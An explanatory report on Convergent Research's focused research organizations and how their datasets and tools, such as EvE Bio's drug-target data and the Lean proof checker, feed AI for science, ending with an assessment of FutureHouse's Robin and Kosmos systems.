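# Convergent Research and AI for Science: Datasets, Tools and Automated Discovery

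## What a focused research organization is and why Convergent Research builds them

Convergent Research is a US nonprofit that launches focused research organizations (FROs). An FRO is a temporary nonprofit team, run much like a start-up, that builds one tool, dataset or piece of software for other scientists and then hands it on. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, founded Convergent with Anastasia Gamick in 2021. They mainly argue that many fields lack shared equipment more than they lack ideas, and that no existing institution has a strong reason to build it. They also expect such tools and datasets to feed AI systems that speed up research, so the shortage matters more as AI improves.

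AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the usual example of the link to AI. It depended on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures that scientists filled over decades. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding* concludes from this that funders should create more archives like it. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* goes further, arguing that once AI makes hypotheses plentiful, the capacity to check them becomes the limit on progress.

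*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) takes DNA sequencing as its model. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent, which made possible work that the developers of sequencing had not foreseen. The paper attributes the fall to a lucky mixture of the government's Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industrial innovation. FROs try to produce that kind of result deliberately, and for much less money.

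### The life of an FRO

For its first FROs, Convergent looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. At the midpoints (20 people, five years, $35 million), that comes to $350,000 per person per year, which is enough to pay industry salaries and buy a good deal of hardware.

An FRO begins with a gap in research, which Convergent's staff look for by questioning scientists, running workshops, supporting white papers and holding open calls. Marblestone and colleagues found that few researchers will sketch such a project unprompted, because they have experiments to do and papers to write, and a sketch is wasted effort without a credible funder. Convergent then rejects any project that another institution could do. The questions and answers on its *Get involved* page list proposals that come close but don't qualify, including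 a bigger budget for a laboratory's existing work, a building where twenty star researchers follow their own ideas, and a start-up that would like nonprofit money. Convergent has also ruled out three or four candidates because they looked too dangerous.

Few proposals become focused research organizations (FROs). Convergent Research's open call with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) drew nearly 100 applications. Five founding teams entered a six-month residency, and two British FROs launched in April 2026.

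An idea that survives selection still needs a donor, since Convergent does not fund FROs itself. It introduces founders to philanthropists, and a gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new organization. This reliance on donors is a weakness in the method, because what gets built depends on what a few dozen funders happen to care about as well as on what scientists lack.

Once a funder shows interest, the founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for passing on the technology, and outside experts review it. The team then builds the technology. Its members are employees, many of them engineers, and much of their work would never make a publishable paper.

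A tool speeds up research only if people use it, so Marblestone and colleagues now treat an FRO as a kind of product development, in which the team has to win users. Each FRO recruits an "impact committee" of experts who give advice and make introductions. The results spread in very different ways. Mathematicians adopt Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, as free open-source software. A new brain-mapping method might become part of another group's much larger project to chart a connectome, the map of connections between a brain's neurons.

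Marblestone and colleagues name the options for an FRO's handover after web address endings. A ".org" is a permanent foundation, a ".gov" is a state-supported public good, and a ".com" is a company. Convergent promises that academics and nonprofits will keep free research use of an FRO's intellectual property even if the technology goes commercial.

The handover is also the least tested stage. By December 2025 only a small number of FROs had turned into new nonprofits, and Marblestone was still expecting the first major commercial spin-outs. Convergent is five years old, so a seven-year FRO could not have finished yet.

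### From a 2020 memo to a dozen organizations

According to Winn's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, the idea came out of conversations among brain-mapping researchers, most of them in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, who later co-founded the AI-for-science lab FutureHouse, turned it into a policy memo in 2020, when they were fellows of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank. They looked back on it in a December 2025 FAS interview, *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. The original plan gave each FRO five years of money up front, after which it would close or spin out. Rodriques now treats the five years as a guideline and is fine with a mission taking three years or seven.

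Convergent grew slowly at first and then fairly quickly. In March 2023 it had $50 million in new philanthropic commitments, enough to launch two more FROs. The total is now almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, according to Convergent Research's *About us* page. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) counts ten FROs in the United States before the two British launches, Echo Labs and Meridial. Echo Labs plans to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems and starts with £7 million. Meridial is building a microscope to follow synapses in living animals and starts with £14 million. The Echo Labs award is around half of the $20 million minimum Convergent set for its first projects, so either the model is getting cheaper or Echo Labs will need more money later.

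Marblestone was due to step down as chief executive and move to an advisory role on December 1, 2026, according to a November announcement on Convergent Research's page *A mission control for frontier technology*.

### The Gap Map and its price

In April 2025 Convergent published the Gap Map, a searchable public list of missing research capabilities. Marblestone compares the entries to small versions of the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble improved the work of every astronomer, though it was not itself a discovery, and no combination of graduate students could have built it.

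How much would it cost to fill the gaps? Marblestone and colleagues think that perhaps 100 to 200 foundational capabilities are both missing and the right shape for an FRO. At Convergent's own prices:

- Low end: 100 gaps × $20 million = $2 billion
- High end: 200 gaps × $50 million = $10 billion

Convergent's $400 million is between 4% and 20% of that. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* puts the US government's research and development portfolio at roughly $200 billion a year, so the whole list would cost 1% to 5% of one year's federal research spending.

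The total is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone what had surprised him most about the map, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone cited its size, "a few hundred" capabilities for a few billion dollars in total. That is about $10 million each, which is the size of an early venture round and half of Convergent's minimum for an FRO. Building three hundred capabilities at full FRO prices would cost $6 billion to $15 billion.

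The list is also incomplete. Marblestone told Patel that it summarizes many conversations with scientists and is "not really comprehensive", so a field that Convergent never asked about will appear to have no gaps. Convergent could easily have missed the need for Lean, for example, because Marblestone came from neuroscience and biology and had assumed that mathematicians needed only whiteboards.

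The estimate also leaves out the later costs of upkeep after the handover, FROs that fail, and the large programs that a cheaper tool is supposed to make possible. Rodriques, for example, would like an FRO to make some kind of data cheaper to collect, and a federal agency then to pay to collect it at scale. The estimate's main strength is that even if it were several times too low, the total would still be small compared with what governments already spend on research.

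### Why others leave the gaps open

Convergent argues that incentives explain why nobody has filled these gaps, even though they are cheap to fill. Universities reward the creativity of individual scientists, as shown by papers and grants. A project that needs a dozen engineers for five years, at industry wages, produces few papers for each of them. Investors need companies to capture the value of what they make, and a company can capture very little from a dataset that anyone may download. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, describes the remaining projects as "neither profitable nor publishable".

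Government sometimes pays for such things, but large agencies and national laboratories are slow to respond to new opportunities. Programs modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, move faster, but they usually divide the work into sub-projects for teams at existing institutions. An FRO has everyone work on one system within a single organization.

The obvious objection is that private investors now fund scientific infrastructure on a scale that philanthropy cannot match. Periodic Labs, a start-up that plans to have AI-guided robots run physics and chemistry experiments, raised more than $300 million in seed money, according to ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* (2025). That one round equals about three quarters of all the funding Convergent has secured since 2021. In January 2026, Convergent publicized the launch of Merge Labs, which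 has $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others for long-term work on ultrasound-based neural technology. Forest Neurotech, one of Convergent's FROs, also works on ultrasound for the brain. Industry also contributed to the fall in the price of sequencing, the founders' model case.

Convergent concedes much of this. It advises applicants that a project that can be a start-up should be one, because venture capital is far more abundant than philanthropic money for science. Rodriques describes FROs as working in many ways like "deep tech" start-ups, with longer timescales and more attention to public goods. The two therefore differ by degree, and the disagreement is about what is lost when a company does the work. Convergent argues that a company may have to change the project until it sells, leaving the science the field needed undone. It could also build the right thing but keep it closed,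 since investors have little reason to want a research tool that is "broadly accessible", as Marblestone and colleagues put it.

This reply is much stronger for some goods than for others. Republic of Science's essay describes the capacity to check hypotheses as a club good, meaning a resource that many can share but whose owner can exclude people who don't pay. A company might well run a robotic laboratory or an instrument as a paid service. Companies have less commercial reason to build open datasets and free software, but they sometimes help pay for them. Funders of Convergent, a nonprofit, include Amazon's cloud business and Harmonic, whose AI system for mathematics relies on Lean.

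### What Convergent got wrong

FROs have been able to recruit good scientists, although technology companies still outbid FROs for some senior posts. Convergent had initially feared that such scientists would refuse to give up academic freedom, or the chance of start-up equity, for a job with an end date.

Setting milestones was harder. Many early proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing specific, quantitative goals into the contract, but the teams found they could not predict the right goals years ahead. Start-up metrics did not help either, since an FRO has no revenue to grow. Convergent now asks for one fixed long-term aim, some go/no-go points at which a team might abandon the project, and near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. The more often a team revises its goals, the harder it is for a funder to tell a wise change of course from a failing project, so Convergent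 sits on the FRO's board and makes that judgment itself.

Some founders also struggled to make big decisions quickly, release work before it felt perfect, or manage a staff that kept growing and changing. Graduate school rarely teaches these skills. Convergent now recommends hiring executive coaches, and bringing in operations and technical leads from industry early. Rodriques thinks another common mistake is to treat the unusual funding as permission to ignore publishing and fundraising. He thinks FROs should publish "early and often", because that is how they find out whether their work is good.

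A fast-moving FRO that runs short of money mid-project cannot easily wait for a philanthropist to decide, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. It would also like a way to fund a small first stage to test whether a full FRO is practical.

These accounts come from the organization's founders. Marblestone and colleagues list an achievement for every FRO they describe and name none that failed, which is a little surprising given that Marblestone says others would call the projects high-risk.

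### Governments take up the idea

The British government was the first to fund FROs. Besides the two ARIA awards, a separate government program gave initial support to Bind Research, an FRO outside Convergent that studies proteins without a fixed shape to make them easier to target with drugs.

The White House recommended long-term agreements with FROs in its 2025 AI Action Plan to accelerate AI innovation and support AI-enabled science. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had also proposed a federal scheme called X-Labs with several kinds of award. X01 awards would go to open-ended institutes, X02 awards to teams that build a defined tool or dataset, much as FROs do, and X03 awards to organizations like Convergent that find and launch such teams.

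The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its own version, called Tech Labs, in December 2025, with up to $1 billion. APS News (2026) reported that the early design covered about three topics. Two to four teams per topic would take part in a nine-month first phase, and then one or two teams per topic would carry out their plans. In May 2026 NSF renamed the program X-Labs and raised the figure to $1.5 billion over ten years. If all of that went to FRO-sized projects, it would pay for 30 to 75 of them.

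NSF's X-Labs funding may not go to FROs as Convergent understands them. NSF wants X-Labs to move beyond "publications and datasets" and produce commercially viable platforms that private investors can scale. But datasets that stay free for everyone are central to the FRO idea, and Rodriques had urged NSF to support work even if it is "deeply pre-commercial". NSF also ties payments to milestones, the part of the DARPA model that gave Convergent the most difficulty.

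NSF is still choosing the program's teams. In September, it completed its list of five topics for 2026, which range from scientific instruments and quantum hardware to AI for physical systems. It released the call for the last topic, the physical limits of computation, in November and has scheduled the introductory webinar for January 13, 2027. As of late November, the program's page listed no winning teams.

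More federal money could follow. The Conference Board reports that in August 2026 the White House science office backed X-Labs and temporary nonprofits for defined scientific problems, and that agencies have instructions to reflect the office's priorities in their fiscal 2028 budget requests. In October NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding their work. If NSF's new office includes X-Labs in its experiments, it could produce the first comparison of the FRO model with ordinary grants that doesn't come from the model's inventors.

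## How FRO datasets and tools feed AI systems

An FRO can help AI by supplying training examples, providing a way to score answers, or making a measurement cheap enough to collect a large dataset. AlphaFold, the usual precedent, needed all three. It learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence by training on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. The organizers of a regular blind contest scored rival programs on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Cheap DNA sequencing had filled other databases with the sequences of related proteins from many species, which AlphaFold compared for clues about which parts of a protein touch.

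Researchers have since used AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million structures, about a thousand for each experiment in the archive it was trained on. But the archive was slow and expensive to build. It took more than 200,000 experiments by thousands of researchers over 50 years, according to *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects* (DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly, 2025). Experts estimate that recreating it would cost $15 billion, according to *AI for science*, the Federation of American Scientists' interview with Tom Kalil, who works on science policy. That is about $75,000 per experiment. Kalil gives no breakdown of the $15 billion, so it only indicates the rough scale of the cost.

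At Convergent's prices, $15 billion would pay for 300 to 750 FROs. No single FRO could build an archive like that by the old methods, so it has to choose a narrower dataset or find a cheaper way to measure. DeBenedictis and her co-authors think scientists could build the next such archive much faster if they first agreed on the data and the quality standards. They propose government grants of $1 million to $5 million to choose and test a dataset, then $10 million to $50 million to collect it.

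### Training data: EvE Bio and Cultivarium

Of Convergent's FROs, EvE Bio comes closest to building a small Protein Data Bank. It started in 2023 with a five-year mission to find out which human proteins approved drugs act on besides their intended targets. Drug companies test for a handful of side targets known to be dangerous and don't examine most others. EvE Bio calls the full table of drugs against targets the "pharmome".

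The drugs are a fixed library of 1,397 compounds, mostly US-approved small molecules. The targets belong to three families: nuclear receptors, which control genes; G-protein coupled receptors, which sense signals outside the cell; and protein kinases, enzymes that act as switches inside the cell. These families include the intended targets of more than half of all approved small-molecule drugs, according to *The Pharmome Map* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, where AI developers download the data.

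EvE Bio tests compounds in two phases, according to its dataset page. The team first tests every compound in every assay at three concentrations, twice each. It then uses fixed rules to choose which compounds go on to a second phase with 11 concentrations, from 10 micromolar down to a millionth of that. The team fits a curve to the results to find the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. Potency is the negative logarithm of that concentration, so a drug that reaches half its maximum effect at 1 micromolar (10⁻⁶ moles per liter) scores 6. The lowest possible score is 5, because 10 micromolar is the highest concentration tested.

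One release held 385,572 results for 159 targets. That total equals 1,397 × 276, which is consistent with 1,397 compounds each being run through all 276 tests. Later releases brought the dataset to more than 476,000 results and 207 targets, according to Drug Target Review's *From fragments to maps*. A release note by mlfearon, *Data Release #9 Now Including 7TM G Protein Pathway Data*, lists 25 more targets, including the receptor that the new weight-loss drugs act on.

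Only about 1% of EvE Bio's results show any activity, but the other 99% may be more valuable because older public data mostly lacks confirmed negatives. A blank in the older data could mean that a drug does nothing to a protein or that nobody tested it, and a model cannot learn the difference from the data. Older results also come from many laboratories with different methods, so a model may learn differences between laboratories along with the chemistry. EvE Bio uses one test format for each family of targets and processes every result the same way.

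Because hits are rare, a model that called every pair inactive would be right 99% of the time but useless, so developers have to score a model on how well it finds the hits. Test results can also be misleading, because a drug that kills the cells can look like one that blocks the receptor, and some compounds interfere with the assay itself. EvE Bio flags both kinds of result but warns that deleting them all would remove some real activity. A bigger limit is that the 1,397 molecules, most of which have already passed clinical trials, are a narrow sample of chemistry, so the data is more reliable for predicting the side effects of existing drugs than the behavior of new ones.

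At least one AI system has used EvE Bio's data. In 2025 FutureHouse released ether0, a language model that reasons about chemistry in words and answers with a molecule or a reaction. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 640,730 problems, 1,663 of them from EvE Bio's third release. The EvE Bio problems were multiple-choice questions about which molecules act on which receptors. A program could check the model's answers to many other chemistry problems, but no program can accurately compute receptor activity, so the laboratory measurements served as the answer key.

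During training, ether0 wrote several answers to each problem, four in the case of multiple-choice questions. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The training software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The software then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right answer. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Such groups could make up 90% of a training batch, so Narayanan and colleagues kept a stock of problems that the model had recently solved only some of the time.

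EvE Bio's data probably contributed little to ether0, since it supplied 0.26% of the problems. ether0 did best on open-ended tasks such as designing molecules, where it beat every general-purpose model in the comparison. On multiple-choice questions, the category that contains EvE Bio's data, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% scored by OpenAI's 2024 model o1. ether0 outscored the general-purpose models when the prompt included one worked example.

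This user also had a connection to the FRO model, which Rodriques, who co-wrote the ether0 paper, helped to propose. Wider use looks modest so far, with 195 downloads in a month on the dataset page in 2026. The third release also carried a noncommercial license, so a company would have needed separate permission to train a product on it, which is awkward for a public good meant to speed up drug discovery.

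Cultivarium, founded in 2021, works on microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. These include most known microbial species, which biologists know only from their DNA. Cultivarium's GenomeSPOT program uses an organism's genome to predict the oxygen, temperature, salinity and acidity it prefers. A microbiologist can then try a few likely conditions instead of dozens. Marblestone and colleagues describe the FRO's software as predicting "growth recipes", but a recipe also needs nutrients, which GenomeSPOT does not predict.

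The idea predates the FRO. In *Harnessing the landscape of microbial culture media to predict new organism–media pairings*, Oberhardt, Zarecki and colleagues (2015) collected more than 18,000 pairings of microbes with growth media and used them to predict new ones. Cultivarium may contribute more to AI later, through the standardized platform for growing microbes in large numbers described on Convergent Research's *Cultivarium* page. Each attempt to grow a microbe there, including failures, could become a training example. For now, GenomeSPOT is a prediction tool for biologists, and Marblestone and colleagues name no other AI system that has learned from Cultivarium's work.

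### A verifier: Lean

Mathematics is easier to mark, because nobody has to run an experiment. Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that the order in which two natural numbers are added does not affect the result. The second line proves this by citing a fact already in Lean's library. Lean confirms that the cited fact matches the claim and accepts the proof. If the second line instead cited `Nat.mul_comm`, the corresponding fact about multiplication, Lean would report an error.

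Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, which converts directly into a reward of 1 or 0, and a model can learn from that reward much as ether0 learned from its answer key. But EvE Bio's answer key covers only the pairs its staff have tested, whereas Lean can check a proof of any theorem someone can write down, including theorems nobody has proved before. Lean also usually checks a proof quickly, while checking a biological prediction can take months.

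Marblestone told Patel that AlphaProof and Harmonic's system are based on this method. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Lean has rivals, such as Rocq and Isabelle, that also check proofs by computer. An AI system's computer-checked proof is therefore evidence of Lean's usefulness only if the system's developers used Lean.

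Even where an AI system did use Lean, the FRO deserves only part of the credit. Microsoft created Lean and developed it for years before Convergent became involved. Volunteer mathematicians wrote most of Mathlib, its library of known facts, without which even a short proof would have to start from nearly nothing. The FRO added full-time engineers to improve and maintain the language. Marblestone and colleagues write that the Lean FRO "helped" DeepMind's systems win silver and "enabled" Aristotle's gold. "Enabled" is probably too strong for the FRO, though fair for Lean as a whole. Without the FRO, DeepMind and Harmonic would probably have used a slower, less polished Lean or paid for the engineering themselves.

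At the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, which people graded. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore doesn't require a formal verifier like Lean. A verifier helps most when a proof is too long for anyone to want to read, or when a model produces thousands of attempts, more than any team could grade.

Lean's reward is the same for a dull theorem as for a deep one. Marblestone expects AI to take over the mechanical parts of proving first, and sees the choice of what to prove as a separate problem. One idea he described to Patel is to reward a theorem for how much it shortens the proofs of other theorems.

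### The specification problem

Lean can also check proofs about software. An engineer states a property that a program must have, for example that nothing a user does in one part of memory can affect another part. An AI system then writes a proof that the code has this property, and Lean checks it. The proof covers every case the property includes, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. Marblestone thinks such proofs could become an important defense as AI gets better at hacking.

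The weak point is the statement being proved. If the theorem above had been mistyped as `a + b = a + b`, Lean would accept a proof, but the proof would be worthless because it would show only that a sum equals itself. That mistake is easy to see in a one-line theorem. Mistakes are harder to spot in the specification for software that helps run a power grid, because the security properties may exist only in the engineers' heads, and those engineers have rarely had to write such properties in formal language. If the specification omits one route of attack, the proof will be valid but the grid will still be exposed to that attack.

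Mathematicians have this problem less, since they usually know exactly which theorem they want. Marblestone said Convergent was incubating a potential FRO on the specification problem, which would have to help people work out what they mean as well as write it down. This work becomes more urgent as AI makes proofs easier to produce, because errors in specifications will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

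### Cheaper measurement: E11 Bio and Parallel Squared

E11 Bio and the Parallel Squared Technology Institute are less directly connected to AI. Each is trying to make a type of measurement cheaper, and someone else would then have to pay to use it to collect data that a model could learn from.

E11 Bio works on connectomes. The standard method cuts a brain into extremely thin slices and images them with an electron microscope, which shows the outlines of cells but few of the molecules inside. E11 Bio instead uses light microscopes, swelling the tissue to make small structures visible and giving neurons colored protein "barcodes" that help tell them apart. Machine-learning software then traces each neuron through the images. Because light does not damage the tissue, the team can wash it and stain it again to see which molecules sit at each connection.

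Marblestone cited a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that the first complete mouse connectome would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio and others in the field aim to cut that about a hundredfold, to the low tens of millions. Marblestone and colleagues list methods for reconstructing neural circuits among E11 Bio's results, but not a whole mouse brain. Even at the target price, a human brain, which is about a thousand times larger, would cost tens of billions if costs rose in proportion to size.

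It is also unclear how a connectome would improve AI. Patel questioned why a map of a brain would be more useful than an artificial neural network, since researchers can already inspect every connection in the network and still struggle to explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that he wants to know the brain's general design, such as how it learns and which innate signals reward it, rather than read individual thoughts off the wiring. He said a connectome would rule out many theories at once. That seems reasonable as neuroscience, but its value for AI depends on timing. Marblestone conceded that the connectome will hardly matter if transformative AI comes within a few years, though he guessed it would take closer to ten.

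A related idea is to train a model to predict both the right label for a picture and a person's brain activity, in the hope that it would learn to process images more as people do. That would require recordings of living brains, which a wiring map does not provide. So far AI has helped E11 Bio more than the reverse. E11 Bio's pipeline depends on machine learning, but neither Marblestone's interview nor the paper by Marblestone and colleagues names an AI system that has learned from its maps.

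Parallel Squared works on single-cell proteomics, the measurement of proteins in individual cells. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, so this data could help train models that predict how a cell responds to a drug. The FRO aims to make single-cell proteomics 100 times cheaper and more accurate. Marblestone and colleagues report that it can now analyze more than 27 times as many samples in parallel while improving quality.

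It would be easy to read this as more than a quarter of the way to the goal, but the two numbers measure different things. Running 27 samples together divides the cost of machine time by 27 and does little for the cost of preparing each sample. If machine time made up 80% of the original cost, the new cost per sample would be:

0.20 + (0.80 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.23

If multiplexing cuts 80% of the cost 27-fold and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the total cost falls about 4.4-fold, and no amount of multiplexing could cut it more than fivefold. The 80% is only an illustration, but whatever the split, the costs that multiplexing doesn't reduce limit the total saving. To become 100 times cheaper, Parallel Squared has to cut nearly every cost in the process. The 27-fold gain is still a real technical result, and E11 Bio has not yet shown a comparable one on price. Marblestone and colleagues name no AI system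 that has used Parallel Squared's protein data.

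## FutureHouse and the attempt to build an AI scientist

FutureHouse is a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that tries to automate the reasoning side of biology. Sam Rodriques founded it in 2023 with Andrew White. Rodriques had helped propose the FRO model three years earlier, and White was a main designer of ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, provided most of the money. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) set out a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". Marblestone and Kalil joined the board.

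FutureHouse is not on Convergent's list of FROs, but Rodriques told Duoto, in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, that it was "very much an FRO" in the kind of project it takes on. In 2023, however, the founders could not write the milestones that an FRO needs because they didn't yet know what an AI scientist would consist of, so they looked for open-ended funding instead.

The two organizations also address different shortages. Convergent mostly builds tools researchers use to take measurements and check results. Rodriques thinks biology is short of human effort too, because one experiment can now test tens of thousands of hypotheses, but nobody has time to come up with that many or to read the thousands of papers published each day. FutureHouse therefore automates reading, forming hypotheses and analyzing data.

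FutureHouse will consider the AI scientist built when a person can give a system a broad quest, such as figuring out how the brain works, and the system forms the hypotheses, runs the experiments, analyzes the data and writes the paper. FutureHouse's two best-known systems, Robin and Kosmos, do not meet this standard because neither runs experiments.

### Why FutureHouse works in language

Many groups that apply AI to biology train models on DNA or protein sequences, which Rodriques calls well-structured spaces. A protein can be written as a string of letters from a fixed alphabet, and a set of chemical concentrations as a list of numbers, so established methods can search both kinds of space. Hypotheses lack this structure because they can be about anything. When cell cultures in Rodriques's laboratory once gave odd results, the cause was a broken gasket leaking a chemical into them, and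 a protein model could not have produced that explanation. Natural language can describe a leaking gasket as easily as a gene, and scientists already use it to record most of what they know.

FutureHouse's plan still includes sequence models as tools. The bottom layer of its design includes AlphaFold, which an AI scientist could use much as a person would.

A system that learns from papers also inherits their faults. Rodriques has complained that the biomedical literature is unreliable in what it includes and what it leaves out. It also contains little about how scientists reason day to day, and he told Duoto that FutureHouse had almost no such data.

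Reading papers was the first task FutureHouse's agents did well. On LitQA, a test of about 250 hard questions about the literature, professional biologists scored about 67% and the best agents about 90%. White compared the questions to trivia and said the real measure would be new discoveries. He said an early version of the reading agent had nearly doubled its score in a year through better software for extracting text and finding open-access papers, without any breakthrough in the algorithm.

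### Robin

FutureHouse's first attempt to join the stages together was Robin, which Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin*. It coordinates three agents. Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyzes data by writing and running code. The team gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The work then went as follows:

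1. Robin and Crow reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language model acting as judge ranked them. The winning idea was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf more debris.
2. Crow reviewed about 400 papers on that process, and Robin named 30 existing drugs that might improve it. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the judge ranked the drugs.
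3. People tested the top five. They treated retinal cells with each drug, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow.
4. Finch analyzed the measurements. One drug stood out, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
5. Robin suggested checking which genes the drug affected. People ran that experiment, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats.
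6. Robin proposed more drugs and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The judge ranks candidates by comparing them in pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), so it compared 300 chosen at random. The software then gave each drug a strength score using a standard model of contests:

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

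A drug with strength 3 should beat a drug with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, whereas two random top tens from a list of 30 would share about 3.3. However, the team had used experts' choices to write the judge's instructions, and the comparison measures agreement with experts, not whether the drugs work.

People did more than handle the cells. Robin recommended testing with fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the scientists used beads because they were available. A person first processed the gene data, and Finch needed carefully written instructions from specialists to give reliable results. Robin also called its agents in almost the same order every time, so the team used a fixed script instead of letting it choose the steps. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) claim in *Demonstrating end-to-end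 scientific discovery with Robin* that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven", which is a little too strong. *The more you automate, the less you see*, an outside comparison of AI scientist systems, gives Robin a clear tick for generating hypotheses but not for carrying out experiments.

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold over untreated cells, while a human scientist who analyzed the same data got 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar except for a background correction in the human analysis, which they say was minimal, so the correction does not explain the gap. Finch can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but repetition won't reveal an error that every run shares.

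The ranking of the two ROCK blockers is also uncertain because the team tested ripasudil, which ranked higher, at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

The idea was new in a fairly narrow sense. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the "wet" form of macular degeneration, and Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 helped poorly performing retinal cells from human donors engulf more material. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose such drugs for the dry form because of this effect. This is a useful connection between existing findings, and they present it as one. They point out that drugs are often repurposed years after the key facts are published, so a machine that reads everything could be valuable even if it never has a more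 original idea.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026. By then the team had confirmed results in retinal cells grown from human stem cells, according to Rodriques and colleagues. They also highlighted another of Robin's candidates, KL001, which acts on the cell's daily clock and has not yet been given to people. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

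### Kosmos

Robin's agents shared little information with one another, and AI agents tend to lose coherence over long tasks. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Robin that addresses both problems with a shared record of findings, called a structured world model.

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. In each cycle, the system starts up to ten tasks, some for literature agents and some for data-analysis agents. It adds a summary of each result to a record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. In one run on why cooling protects the brains of mice, the data-analysis agents found that the chemical building blocks of DNA and RNA had changed most. A literature agent then found that cells short of heat or oxygen often recycle those building blocks to save energy, and the data-analysis agents then tested rival explanations. At the end,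 Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

A run takes up to 12 hours. On average it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, with 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers read. To test accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check each one without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. They published percentages, which imply these counts:

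| Type of statement | Supported | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The weakest category matters most because a discovery is usually an interpretation. Its rate is also the least certain, since it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a current version may well do better.

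In the mouse study, for example, Kosmos ruled out the possibility that cells were making new building blocks, even though the data recorded amounts at a single moment and so could not show how fast cells were making anything. In a study of heart scarring, it identified 31 of the 32 proteins that a human analysis had found, but then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a binding site that doesn't appear in the standard databases. Kosmos also made some new findings that were correct. From data on solar-cell manufacture, it found that the current falls steadily as solvent vapor increases, and the researchers who had collected the data later confirmed this.

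Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries. Three reproduce results people had already obtained, and four add something new, ranging from extra evidence for a known effect to a proposed mechanism of aging in neurons.

### Six months of work in a day

FutureHouse's website equates one day of its AI scientist with six months of human research. Mitchener and colleagues estimated the human equivalent of a Kosmos run in two ways. The first adds up the tasks, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for a data analysis and 174 working hours in a month. With the average figures for a run:

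- Reading: 1,500 papers × 0.25 hours = 375 hours
- Analysis: 166 analyses × 2 hours = 332 hours
- Total: 707 hours ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

For the second, they asked collaborating academic groups how long the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken to produce. The six-month claim comes from the average of the seven estimates, which was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

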